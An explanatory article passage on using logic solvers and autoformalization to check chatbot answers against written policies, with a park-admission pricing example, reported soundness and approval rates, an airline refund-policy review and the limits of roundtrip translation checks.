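One example is a park that charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in groups of five at 60 cents each and use each credit as a dollar toward up to half the admission. Using credits limits the discount to 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks if she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough.

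Without credits, she would pay $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, 35 cents too much. With credits, the admission rises to $38.13, but 15 credits cover $15 of it and cost $9. Her total is then $35.34 with tax, so she can get in. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the solution with credits.

The service is very cautious. In a test with 1,689 decisions, it approved only 10 wrong answers, which An and colleagues report as 99.4 percent soundness. But it also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 percent. A service that approved nothing would have perfect soundness, so someone who receives an approval learns more from the share of approvals that were wrong, about one in 18.

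Nobody had reviewed the rules for that test. Reviewing an airline's refund policy took several hours. It raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and eliminated wrong approvals. But these results come from only 62 questions, and the reviewers had kept back only about a third of them.

The review also exposed problems in the policy itself. The policy first ruled out refunds for anyone who missed a flight that operated, but later promised refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. A human reader treats the second rule as an exception, but the software had translated the two rules into a contradiction. The policy also offered refunds for delays of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one, and only the airline could settle the question.

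Other researchers check the translation itself. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference reveals a mistake, but equivalent versions could share the same misreading. *VeriCoT* (2025), which applies similar checks to a model's reasoning, acknowledges that proving the formal version does not guarantee that the original text or its assumptions are correct.

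Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a correct conclusion can mislead readers. For instance, "some customers received the code" is logically true if all of them did, but most readers would assume that some did not.

The park's policy is ambiguous, and a proof cannot resolve the ambiguity. The calculation above applies the tax to what the visitor spends, including the $9 for credits. If "the final expense" means the $38.13 admission, the tax is higher, her total is $35.94, and the chatbot was right that she can't get in. A solver can prove either answer from the corresponding rule. Someone at the park has to decide which rule was meant, and the English restatement helps only if it makes that person notice that there are two.
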